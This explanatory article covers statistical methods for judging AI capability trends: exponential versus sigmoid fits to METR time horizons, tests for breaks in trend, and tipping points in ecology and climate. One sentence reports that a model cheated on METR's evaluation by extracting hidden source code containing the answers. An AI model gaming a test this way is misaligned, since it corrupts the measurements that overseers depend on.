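METR's 2025 paper plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a nearly straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR rejects a logistic trend because it sees no slowdown, and warns that fitting a logistic curve using only data from its left side can give "wildly different asymptotes".

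Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a sigmoid, here a logistic curve in release date, to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, before the paper appeared. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

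Much of that gap comes from the choice of loss, the measure of error that a fit minimises. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in minutes, while METR minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 adds more than a thousand times as much to the loss as a 10% miss on GPT-4, so the newest models largely determine the fit. The two misses count equally in logarithms. A single miss of 71 minutes could produce a mean squared error of 340 across 15 models.

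Ge and colleagues also tried a model with two exponential components, which can match METR's single exponential arbitrarily closely if the second component shrinks towards zero. It could therefore have scored about 340 as well, but it scored 2,875 because they had fitted it to success on individual tasks. They acknowledge that comparing models fitted with different losses is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters.

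Whether a logistic curve has an inflection also depends on the vertical axis. On a logarithmic axis it has none, because its slope, k(1 − x/K), falls from the start. On METR's logarithmic plot, the sigmoid therefore predicts that growth slows throughout and falls to half its initial rate at the midpoint.

The theoretical argument in the preprint concerns capabilities that multiply. Ge and colleagues treat a model's overall capability as its base capability, from training on text, multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Their theorem takes a simpler product of k sigmoids with midpoints at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

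f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and α ≥ 2.

Here x is time and k is the number of components. Each factor grows like e^x well before its midpoint and is close to 1 well after it. While no component has saturated, the product grows like e^(kx). Passing each midpoint then removes one factor of e^x from the growth, so with three components the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. The theorem bounds the product at every stage, and after the last midpoint the bounds are 1/4 and 1.

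So a series of S-curves can look like an exponential on a noisy plot, and past exponential growth doesn't guarantee more of it. The theorem can't be used to predict when growth will stop, because it fixes the number of components in advance, and a new component would restore the growth. Ge and colleagues say that their model has a plateau built in unless there is another breakthrough.

### How the sigmoid fared on later models

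The date of the midpoint is enough to estimate the fitted curve's ceiling. The last model released before the midpoint, 6 June 2025, was o3, with a horizon of 92 minutes, and the next was Grok 4, with 110. If the curve passes between these horizons, it is at about 100 minutes at the midpoint, and its ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 then gives a k of about 0.0085 per day. This curve predicts a horizon of 3.0 hours for a model released in early February 2026 and can never exceed 3.3 hours.

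METR has changed its measurements since then, which complicates the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lee gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3 hours after these changes, about 1.31 times the old value. The sigmoid in the table is scaled by the same factor, which raises its ceiling to about 4.4 hours. For comparison, the table also includes an exponential that starts at GPT-5's 3 hours and doubles every seven months.

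| Model | Date | Sigmoid | Seven-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Released December 2025 | 3.6 hours | 4.5 hours | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 3.9 hours | 5.4 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | 4.0 hours | 6.1 hours | At least 16 hours |

Both curves were too low, but the sigmoid was further off each time. It was too low by a factor of about 3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 4 for Claude Mythos Preview.

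The later estimates are rough. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little to set an upper limit with. METR also warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. But testing a low ceiling requires only a lower limit, and 5 hours is above the estimated ceiling of 4.4 hours. The margin is thin for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, given how roughly the ceiling was estimated, but it is wide for Claude Mythos Preview.

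An error in the human completion times probably wouldn't explain the gap between the sigmoid's prediction and the estimate either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If it shifted all horizons by the same factor, the sigmoid's ceiling would shift by that factor too, and the ratio between prediction and estimate would stay the same.

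Newer models are harder to use as a test. In June METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, it added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models were weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

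The November finding also bears on the two-component model, which Ge and colleagues expected to follow METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. Continued exponential growth counts against that forecast, though only for tasks whose success a program can check. The preprint's more general warning still holds. METR had placed the sigmoid's midpoint far in the future, but using another loss and adding a few more models moved it into the past, so neither date deserved much trust. The later results rule out a ceiling near 4 hours, but they are consistent with either an exponential or a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours.

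### Comparing the rival curves

An analyst should choose a loss that matches the errors in the data before fitting any curve. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends from less than half the estimate to more than five times it. Such errors are closer to proportional than to a fixed number of minutes, which is a reason to fit the logarithm. An analyst who cares about the absolute size of a miss could use error in minutes instead, but should then refit every rival curve to minimise it.

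The candidate curves should include an exponential, a logistic curve and, if someone is claiming a threshold, a curve with a break. The analyst fits each one to the earlier points and scores it on later points left out of the fit. For horizons, the analyst could fit the curves to models released up to August 2025 and score the predictions for the next six months. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling reproduces an exponential, so the logistic will nearly always fit the earlier points at least as well. Its extra parameter, like a break, is justified only if it improves the later predictions. Ge and colleagues call for this kind of comparison as more data arrive.

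A single best-fitting value for the ceiling, K, hides how weakly the data constrain it. To find the range the data allow, the analyst can fix K at a series of values, refit k and t0 for each, and keep every ceiling whose errors stay within the measurement error. For the first six exponential points in the earlier table and an allowed error of 7%, this keeps every ceiling from about 100 upwards, so the ceiling should be reported as "at least 100", about three times the latest reading. If the next reading were 64, a ceiling of 100 would be ruled out, because that curve predicts 48. The lowest allowed ceiling would then rise to somewhat over 200, again about three times the latest reading, and there would still be no upper limit.

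## Testing capability data for a break in trend

The exponential and sigmoid curves that people fitted to METR's time horizons each use a single formula for the whole period. A series can also switch formulas at some date, called a changepoint, and a forecaster who misses the switch will extrapolate the wrong slope. In capability data, the input is usually a model's release date, and the output is a score or the logarithm of a time horizon.

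### Three ways for a trend to change

Let y be the output, t the release date, T the date of the supposed break and e a random error. The starting point is a single straight line:

y = a + bt + e.

A jump in level adds a constant c to every model released from T onwards:

y = a + bt + cD + e, where D is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards.

A change in slope puts a kink at T, where the slope goes from b to b + d:

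y = a + bt + d(t − T)D + e.

A smooth acceleration has no special date. The simplest version is a quadratic, whose slope b + 2qt rises a little every day:

y = a + bt + qt² + e, with q above zero.

Two unconnected lines, one on each side of T, allow a jump and a kink together.

These regressions give different forecasts. Suppose an index that used to gain 8 points a year now gains 15. If the trend has a kink, the index should gain another 15 next year. If it is accelerating smoothly, it should gain more than 15, and if the extra points came from a single jump, it should go back to gaining 8.

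### Fixed dates and searched dates

The economist Gregory Chow's test of 1960 applies to a date chosen before anyone looks at the data. The analyst fits one line to all n models and adds up the squared residuals, the gaps between points and line, to get S0. Fitting separate lines before and after T gives a second sum, S1. It cannot exceed S0, because two lines can always copy one. The statistic compares the improvement per extra coefficient with the scatter that remains:

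F = ((S0 − S1)/2) / (S1/(n − 4)).

In an invented series of 20 models with S0 = 10 and S1 = 6, F is 2/0.375, or about 5.3. Without a break, F would exceed 3.63 only 5% of the time, so the analyst rejects the single line.

That critical value is correct only if the break date was chosen without using the data. More often, the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one where the two lines fit best. Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic over all candidate dates, which statisticians call the sup-F. It is usually larger than the statistic at a single date chosen in advance, so it needs a higher critical value. Donald Andrews worked out how much higher in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993).

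Andrews used the Wald statistic W, which is about 2F when the test concerns two coefficients. Its 5% critical value is 5.99 for a fixed date and about 11.7 for a search over the middle 70% of the sample. In a large sample with no break, the chance that W exceeds a value w at one fixed date is exp(−w/2), which is 0.3% for 11.7. The search is therefore as likely to produce a false positive as about 18 independent tests that each use 11.7 as the threshold. In the invented series W is 10.7, which is convincing evidence of a break if the date was fixed in advance but is below the critical value for a date found by searching.

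Andrews's critical values assume a large sample, but many capability series have fewer than 20 points, so a bootstrap is safer. The analyst creates thousands of artificial series without a break by adding reshuffled residuals to the single fitted line, repeats the whole search on each, and counts how often the sup-F is at least as large as the real one.

### Several breaks, or a smooth curve

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error. It then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than searching for one would by chance. Short series limit what the method can find, because two breaks in 15 models leave about five models per line, and a line fits any two points perfectly.

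Bayesian changepoint methods give every candidate date a probability instead of choosing a single date. If all dates are equally likely beforehand and the errors are normal, a date's probability is roughly proportional to S1^(−n/2). Suppose the best date in the invented series leaves a squared error of 6.0 and a date two months later leaves 6.3. The best date is then only about 1.6 times as probable as the later one, since (6.3/6.0)^10 ≈ 1.6. The analyst can also assign a prior probability to there being no break at all.

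Neither method can distinguish a break from a smooth acceleration if the only alternative tested is a straight line, because either model would fit better than the line. An information criterion can compare all three models. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), n ln(S/n) + p ln n, where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors, and p is the number of fitted parameters, including the break date if it was found by searching the data. A lower BIC is better.

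| Curve for the 20 invented models | S | p | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.0 | 2 | −7.9 |
| Two lines with a searched break | 6.0 | 5 | −9.1 |
| Quadratic | 6.5 | 3 | −13.5 |

The two lines fit most closely, but the quadratic has the lowest BIC because it has fewer parameters. An analyst who compared only the two lines and the single straight line would have reported a break.

A more direct test for a forecaster is a curve's error on later data, as suggested above for METR's horizons. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applied this test to four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and repeated the test as it extended that part one point at a time. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch decided beforehand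 that its main criterion would be the error over the next six months.

On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast each measure well, so the test is stronger evidence for acceleration than for a break.

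*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar result for the time horizon. It fitted four smooth trajectories, including a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon and a curve that levels off. The trajectories' scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, but their long-range forecasts diverged widely. The re-analysis did not fit a broken line, and its author acknowledges a visible kink when the older models are included.

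### One scale for 38 benchmarks

A single benchmark, or standard test, is too narrow for a long trend: early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks to get a longer series. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, modelled the score of model m on benchmark b as

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ is the logistic function defined earlier.

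C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team estimated these values from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any bend in the capability trend over time does not come from an assumption about time.

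A straight line fitted to the models that set a record when released rose by 0.55 units a year. When the fit allowed one break, the best date for it was April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of two that the team was looking for. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

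Ho and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data. When the growth of every simulated model suddenly doubled, the method detected the change within two to three months at moderate noise. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

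With so many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of a real acceleration. If 20% of cases contained real accelerations and the method caught all of them, only 40% of alarms would be correct. The detection rule is probably the cause, because it flags an acceleration whenever the ratio of the two fitted slopes passes a set value, without accounting for noise or for the search over dates. Ho and colleagues call the rule ad hoc and recommend combining it with other evidence. Their simulations also contained only straight lines and sudden changes of slope, so they do not show whether the method can distinguish a sudden change from a smooth acceleration.

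### Later readings of the Epoch index

Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after, and describes estimates from before 2023 as very uncertain.

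A later analysis by Epoch AI instead starts from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Since then the record has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The form of the regression may explain the five months between the two dates. Suppose the record rose by 6 points a year, jumped by J points in September 2024 and then rose by 14 points a year. A regression that allows a kink but no jump must join the two lines, which meet J/8 years before the jump. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, scored 3.9 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best non-reasoning model of that month. A jump of that size would put the fitted kink about six months early, in March 2024. A regression that allows both a jump and a kink would avoid this error.

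The index shows little sign of a second break. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would give about 165 in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 that month. Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so the break dates need to be checked against the recalculated scores.

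### How the start date changes METR's doubling time

Analysts often compare the trend over different periods instead of searching for a break. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three start dates, on its original tasks and on a revised set. The last two columns below extrapolate using the doubling times from the revised set, starting from the 320-minute time horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 in that update.

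| Start of the data | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year | Horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | 93 hours |

The choice of start date changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold. A steady exponential would give about the same doubling time in every row, apart from noise. The shortening doubling time suggests an acceleration, but a kink and a smooth curve would both produce it. The three periods also overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

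The size of the speed-up depends on the comparison too. The ratio of the first doubling time in the table to the last is 2.2. Ho and colleagues quote 1.75, from METR's earlier finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. Epoch's break in October 2024 gives a speed-up of 1.4.

Much of the early evidence was weak. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says that METR's first hint of a faster trend in 2024 was based on six models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's confidence intervals are too wide to reveal a change over a few months. For example, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months apart and clearly differ in ability, but their intervals overlap substantially.

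### TasteVal: one set of runs, two results

A break can also appear in only one of two outputs calculated from the same runs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design and interpret experiments. On each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model under test proposed experiments, and a second model, the same in every test, coded and ran them. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

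They calculated two outputs. The compute multiplier compares the computing time that the expert and the model need to reach the same score, so a model that matches the expert's final result in half the time gets 2. The performance multiplier compares the final scores regardless of time, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

For each output, Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in trend among the 17 models that were at the frontier when released, and used a bootstrap to test the significance of the largest F-statistic (the sup-F). The compute multiplier had a clear break on 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was released, with a sup-F of 26.5 and a p-value below 0.001. It doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Its sup-F occurred at the same date but was only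 7.2, with a p-value of 0.12.

The 95% interval for the newer doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. For the older one, which is based on six models, it is 6.6 to 54 months. The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Resampling the tasks and runs gave 11 December as the best date in 48% of draws, and the date of a nearby model release in most of the others.

The scores of four models suggest how the two outputs can disagree.

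| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From o1 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier rose 1.7-fold. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by only 13%, but the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Diminishing returns within a run would explain the difference. Suppose an expert gets 90% of their final score in the first 10 hours and needs 30 more hours for the rest. A model that ends at 90% of the expert's score has a compute multiplier of 0.25, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% rise in the score quadruples the multiplier. Steady improvement in scores could therefore make the compute multiplier rise faster as models approach the expert's level, without any sudden change in the models.

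The contrast does not prove that this happened, or that performance has no break. A p-value of 0.12 from 17 models may only mean that the sample is too small. An F of 7.2 corresponds to a W of about 14.4, above Andrews's 11.7, so this break would also be significant under the large-sample table. The bootstrap is the better guide for so few models, but the result is more borderline than the *TasteVal* abstract implies when it reports "no acceleration". One significant and one non-significant result also do not show that the two trends differ. A direct test would search for a break in the difference between their logarithms.

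Whatever caused it, the break in computing time matters for forecasting how fast AI could do research on a fixed amount of hardware. It is weaker evidence that the models' ability changed abruptly. The tasks also have quick and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks.

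### Measuring a jump in years of progress

The p-value of a break depends on the number of points as well as on the size of the change, so a separate measure of size is useful. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expresses a jump as the number of years the previous trend would have needed to cover it:

(new value − value predicted by the old trend) / old rate per year.

For exponential trends, the measure uses the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts applied it to historical technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* and found ten events that were each equal to more than a hundred years of earlier progress on at least one metric, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. The investigation lists another 53 that were smaller or less certain. AI Impacts looked partly where people already suspected a jump, so these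 counts do not measure how common jumps are among technologies.

The jumps in AI are small on this scale. o1-mini's lead of 3.9 points on the Epoch index equals about eight months of progress at the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year. In *TasteVal*, GPT-5.2 had a compute multiplier of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released seventeen days earlier. The difference is 1.2 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the old rate.

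The measure depends heavily on that old rate. A doubling counts as 14 months of progress in a field that doubles every 14 months, but as 70 years in a field that grows by 1% a year. The measure is also zero for a pure kink, however much the slope changes, so it can supplement a test for a break but not replace one.

### Errors that look like breaks

Five problems are common in capability data, and each leaves a trace that an analyst can look for.

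- **Few points.** The break weakens or moves when the analyst drops one or two models. In *TasteVal*, the break in the compute multiplier passed the 5% level in at least 91% of resampled datasets under nearly every variation of the analysis, but in 82% without the two newest models.
- **Frontier-only selection.** A series of record-holders includes models that scored well by luck and leaves out later models that fell just short. More frequent releases also produce more records. The trend then changes when the analyst adds models that set no record. Epoch AI repeated its comparison with all the main numbered releases of three large developers and with daily values, and its broad conclusions held.
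- **Correlated errors.** Successive models share methods and training data, so their residuals tend to stay above or below the line for long stretches. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance, the usual formula inflates W about threefold. The 10.7 in the invented series would shrink to about 3.6, below even the bar for a fixed date. Reshuffling residuals one at a time does not fix this, but reshuffling them in blocks can.
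- **Changed test sets.** Old and new models move in opposite directions when someone re-scores them. In METR's revision, two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons and GPT-5 gained 55%. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the implied doubling time fell from 6.2 months to 4.9, although the models were the same.
- **Saturated benchmarks.** Scores bunch near the top and the upper ends of the intervals stretch out, which can look like a slowdown. Scores bunched near zero can produce a false acceleration when they begin to rise. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the revised task set as nearly saturated. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range where the best models of 2025 stood.

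Agreement between measures does not rule these problems out. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmarks depend partly on the models they are meant to measure. The 2024 acceleration in both the Epoch index and METR's horizon could therefore be a shared artefact. Both measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

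### What a break leaves open about its cause

The date of a break in trend narrows the list of possible causes only if few things changed around that time. In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, put more effort into reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) and let models use more computing time per answer. Epoch AI notes that these changes came within the same few months, so the timing of the break is not enough to tell their effects apart.

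A series that a suspected cause should not have affected can help test whether that cause produced the break. On Epoch's fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions, so the straight-line fit is consistent with the training changes having caused the acceleration on the other measures. But the index covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a break might have gone undetected.

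A break in a capability's trend over time does not necessarily mean there is a threshold in whatever drives the capability. If a score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and developers begin to increase compute twice as fast, the score will show a kink when plotted against date but not when plotted against compute. An analyst who suspects a threshold should therefore check both plots. Reasoning models complicate this check because part of their improvement comes from computing time spent after training.

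The shape of the trend after the break also gives some evidence about its cause. A single change of method should produce one kink and then a straight line, while AI systems that speed up AI research could make the slope rise repeatedly. The Epoch index has stayed close to a straight line since September 2024, which fits a single change better, although an early and weak feedback effect could be too small to see in two years of scores.

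## Testing for two stable states: bifurcations, hysteresis and tipping points

A changepoint test can show when a series changed abruptly, but not why. One possible cause is that a slow change in the input removed the stable state the system was in, and the system moved to another. A change in the number or stability of a system's steady states is called a bifurcation. Identifying one matters in practice because a system with two stable states may stay in the new one even after the input returns to its old value.

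### The saddle-node bifurcation

Take a system whose output x changes at the rate

dx/dt = r + x²,

where r is the control parameter. A steady state is a value of x at which this rate is zero. If r is negative there are two, at x = −√(−r) and x = +√(−r). The lower one is stable, because x falls if it is slightly above that state and rises if it is slightly below. The upper one is unstable, because x moves away from it in either direction. As r rises the two states approach each other, and at r = 0 they meet and vanish. For positive r, x rises without limit. This is the saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold.

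To find how fast x recovers from a small push u, substitute x = −√(−r) + u, which gives

du/dt = −2√(−r)·u + u².

The last term is negligible for small u, so the disturbance shrinks exponentially at the rate 2√(−r). At r = −1, it falls to 37% of its size in half a unit of time. At r = −0.01 this takes 5 units, and at r = −0.0001 it takes 50. The stable state also becomes more sensitive to r as recovery slows, because its slope with respect to r, 1/(2√(−r)), is one divided by the recovery rate.

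Just beyond the fold, x slows to a speed of r as it passes the point where the two states merged. Integrating dx/(r + x²) over all x gives a passage time of π/√r, which is 31 units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001. A system that has already lost its stable state can therefore look stable for a long time.

An experimenter who raises r steadily will also see the change late. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, illustrates this with an equation of the same form, in which r rises from −1 to 1 over 15 units of time. At that speed, x runs away only once r reaches about 0.6, so a threshold estimated from the sweep would be far too high.

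### Hysteresis

A cubic term stops the runaway and gives x somewhere to go:

dx/dt = h + x − x³.

The steady states satisfy h = x³ − x. The folds are where the slope of that curve, 3x² − 1, is zero, at x = −0.58 (h = 0.385) and x = 0.58 (h = −0.385). Between those two values of h, there are two stable states with an unstable one in the middle. The table shows what happens when an experimenter raises h from −0.4 to 0.4 and lowers it again, waiting at each step for x to settle.

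| h | x on the way up | x on the way down |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As h increases, x rises gradually to −0.58, then jumps to 1.15 when h passes 0.385. As h decreases, x stays on the upper branch until h falls below −0.385, where x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. A tiny increase in h caused the upward jump, but reversing it takes a decrease of 0.77. This dependence on whether h is rising or falling is called hysteresis, and a magnet in a reversing field traces a similar loop. If a second input weakens the x term, the folds move together and merge at a point called a cusp, beyond which x changes smoothly with h.

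### Clear and turbid lakes

Shallow lakes are the standard ecological example. The control parameter is the supply of nutrients such as phosphorus, and the output is the amount of algae, which ecologists measure by the pigment chlorophyll-a.

*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two states that each maintain themselves. In clear water, plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, tiny animals that eat algae. In turbid water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and feeding fish stir up the mud, and fish eat the unsheltered zooplankton, so the algae multiply.

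*Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* simulates a lake that can be either clear or turbid at phosphorus loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. The clear lake turns turbid when the load rises above 3.7, but it clears again only when the load falls below 1.3, which is 65% lower.

The field evidence is less clear. Scheffer reports that some lakes switch repeatedly between clear and turbid with no obvious external cause, and that temporarily reducing the fish stock can often turn a turbid lake into a stable clear one. The fish removals are better evidence of two stable states, because an unmeasured input could explain the spontaneous switching, but a lake with only one stable state should become turbid again once the fish return.

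*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) looked for two states in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. The tests rely on averaging each lake's measurements over several years. If every lake has one state for a given nutrient level, averaging removes year-to-year noise and the lakes move closer to a single line. If there are two lasting states, averaging separates the lakes into two groups, which one line cannot fit.

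Among the 99 lakes in the five-year comparison, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in chlorophyll in a single year and 83% in five-year averages, so averaging brought the lakes closer to a single line. Neither the chlorophyll values nor the deviations from the line fell into two groups. Simulated lakes with two states showed the opposite pattern, even when some changed state during the record.

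This is strong evidence against two lasting states being common in these lakes, but it does not rule them out in individual lakes. In the simulations, data with occasional, unstable switches looked most like data with no second state. The five-year result also relies on about a ninth of the lakes.

Evidence of thresholds is scarce in other ecosystems too. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters, in which very few cases met the criteria for a true regime shift. They also cite a large meta-analysis in which threshold responses were rarely detectable. Short and noisy records can hide a threshold that does exist. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of ecological tipping points use models, partly because field data of the required length and quality are rare.

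Models also show that a steep response need not involve two stable states. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* used 20,000 random sets of parameters to simulate reefs where grazing animals keep seaweed from displacing coral. In the simpler of its two models, only about 6% of the sets produced two stable states, yet in about 70% the reef went from coral to seaweed over a very narrow range of grazing. When the model distinguished growth stages of seaweed, about 75% of the sets tested produced two stable states. Both models can produce a steep curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell whether restoring the grazers would bring back the coral.

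### Tipping by bifurcation, noise or rate

A system can also leave a stable state that still exists. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms. In bifurcation tipping, the input removes the stable state or makes it unstable. In noise tipping, random disturbances push the system out of it. In rate tipping, the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

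Their simplest example of rate tipping is closely related to the fold. Let

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where μ is a positive constant and the input λ rises at a constant speed v. For any fixed λ there is a stable state at −λ − √μ and an unstable one at −λ + √μ. Changing λ moves both states equally, so they never meet. Now measure the output relative to the moving states with y = x + λ. Adding the speed of λ gives

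dy/dt = (v − μ) + y²,

which is the saddle-node equation with r = v − μ. The system keeps up if v is below μ and runs away if v stays above it. With μ = 1, a speed of 0.9 is safe however far λ travels. At a speed of 1.1, a system that starts in the stable state passes the unstable one after about 8 units of time, and stopping λ after that will not bring it back.

A slow sweep of the input misses rate tipping. An experimenter could move λ through its whole range at a speed of 0.1, see no threshold, and wrongly conclude that any change in λ is safe.

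Noise has a different effect on a slow sweep: it triggers the switch before the fold, at an input that varies between runs. If random shocks of variance σ² per unit of time disturb the saddle-node system, the average wait before it escapes is approximately

(π/√|r|) · exp(8|r|^(3/2)/(3σ²)).

With σ² = 0.1, the wait for noise to trigger a switch is about 55,000 time units at r = −0.5 but only about 180 at r = −0.25. A slower sweep spends longer at each value of r, so the switch tends to come earlier. If the switch happens at different inputs across repeated sweeps, that is therefore a sign of noise.

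Ashwin and colleagues found all three mechanisms in one simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which warming melts ice and the darker surface absorbs more sunlight. Gradually dimming the sun removed the warm state. Noise alone could also drive the temperature out of the warm state. When two parameters describing the ice shifted smoothly to new values, the temperature recovered if the rate parameter was 0.18 per year but ran away if it was 0.19.

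### Early warning from slow recovery

A system recovers from disturbances more slowly as it approaches a fold, so a falling recovery rate may help predict one. If the recovery rate is α and small random shocks of strength σ keep disturbing the system, its fluctuations around the stable state have a variance of σ²/(2α), and readings taken a time Δt apart have a correlation of exp(−αΔt). Both rise as α falls, because each shock lasts longer and adds to the next. This effect is called critical slowing down. Detecting it requires a long enough record of the system's fluctuations, but no knowledge of its equations.

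| r | Recovery rate | Variance relative to r = −1 | Correlation one unit of time apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

Most of the increase in variance comes late, as the variance only doubles over the first three-quarters of the approach from r = −1 to the fold. Fluctuations also become slower near the fold, so a record of a given length contains fewer independent readings and the estimates get worse. For a record of 50 time units, the standard error of the variance is about 20% of its value at r = −0.25 and 45% at r = −0.01.

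Some attempts to predict transitions in ancient climate records appear to have succeeded. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an analysis of Pacific sediment that gave an "excellent prediction" for the end of a warm greenhouse climate about 34 million years ago. But researchers chose such records because they knew a transition followed, and selecting records this way can create a false signal.

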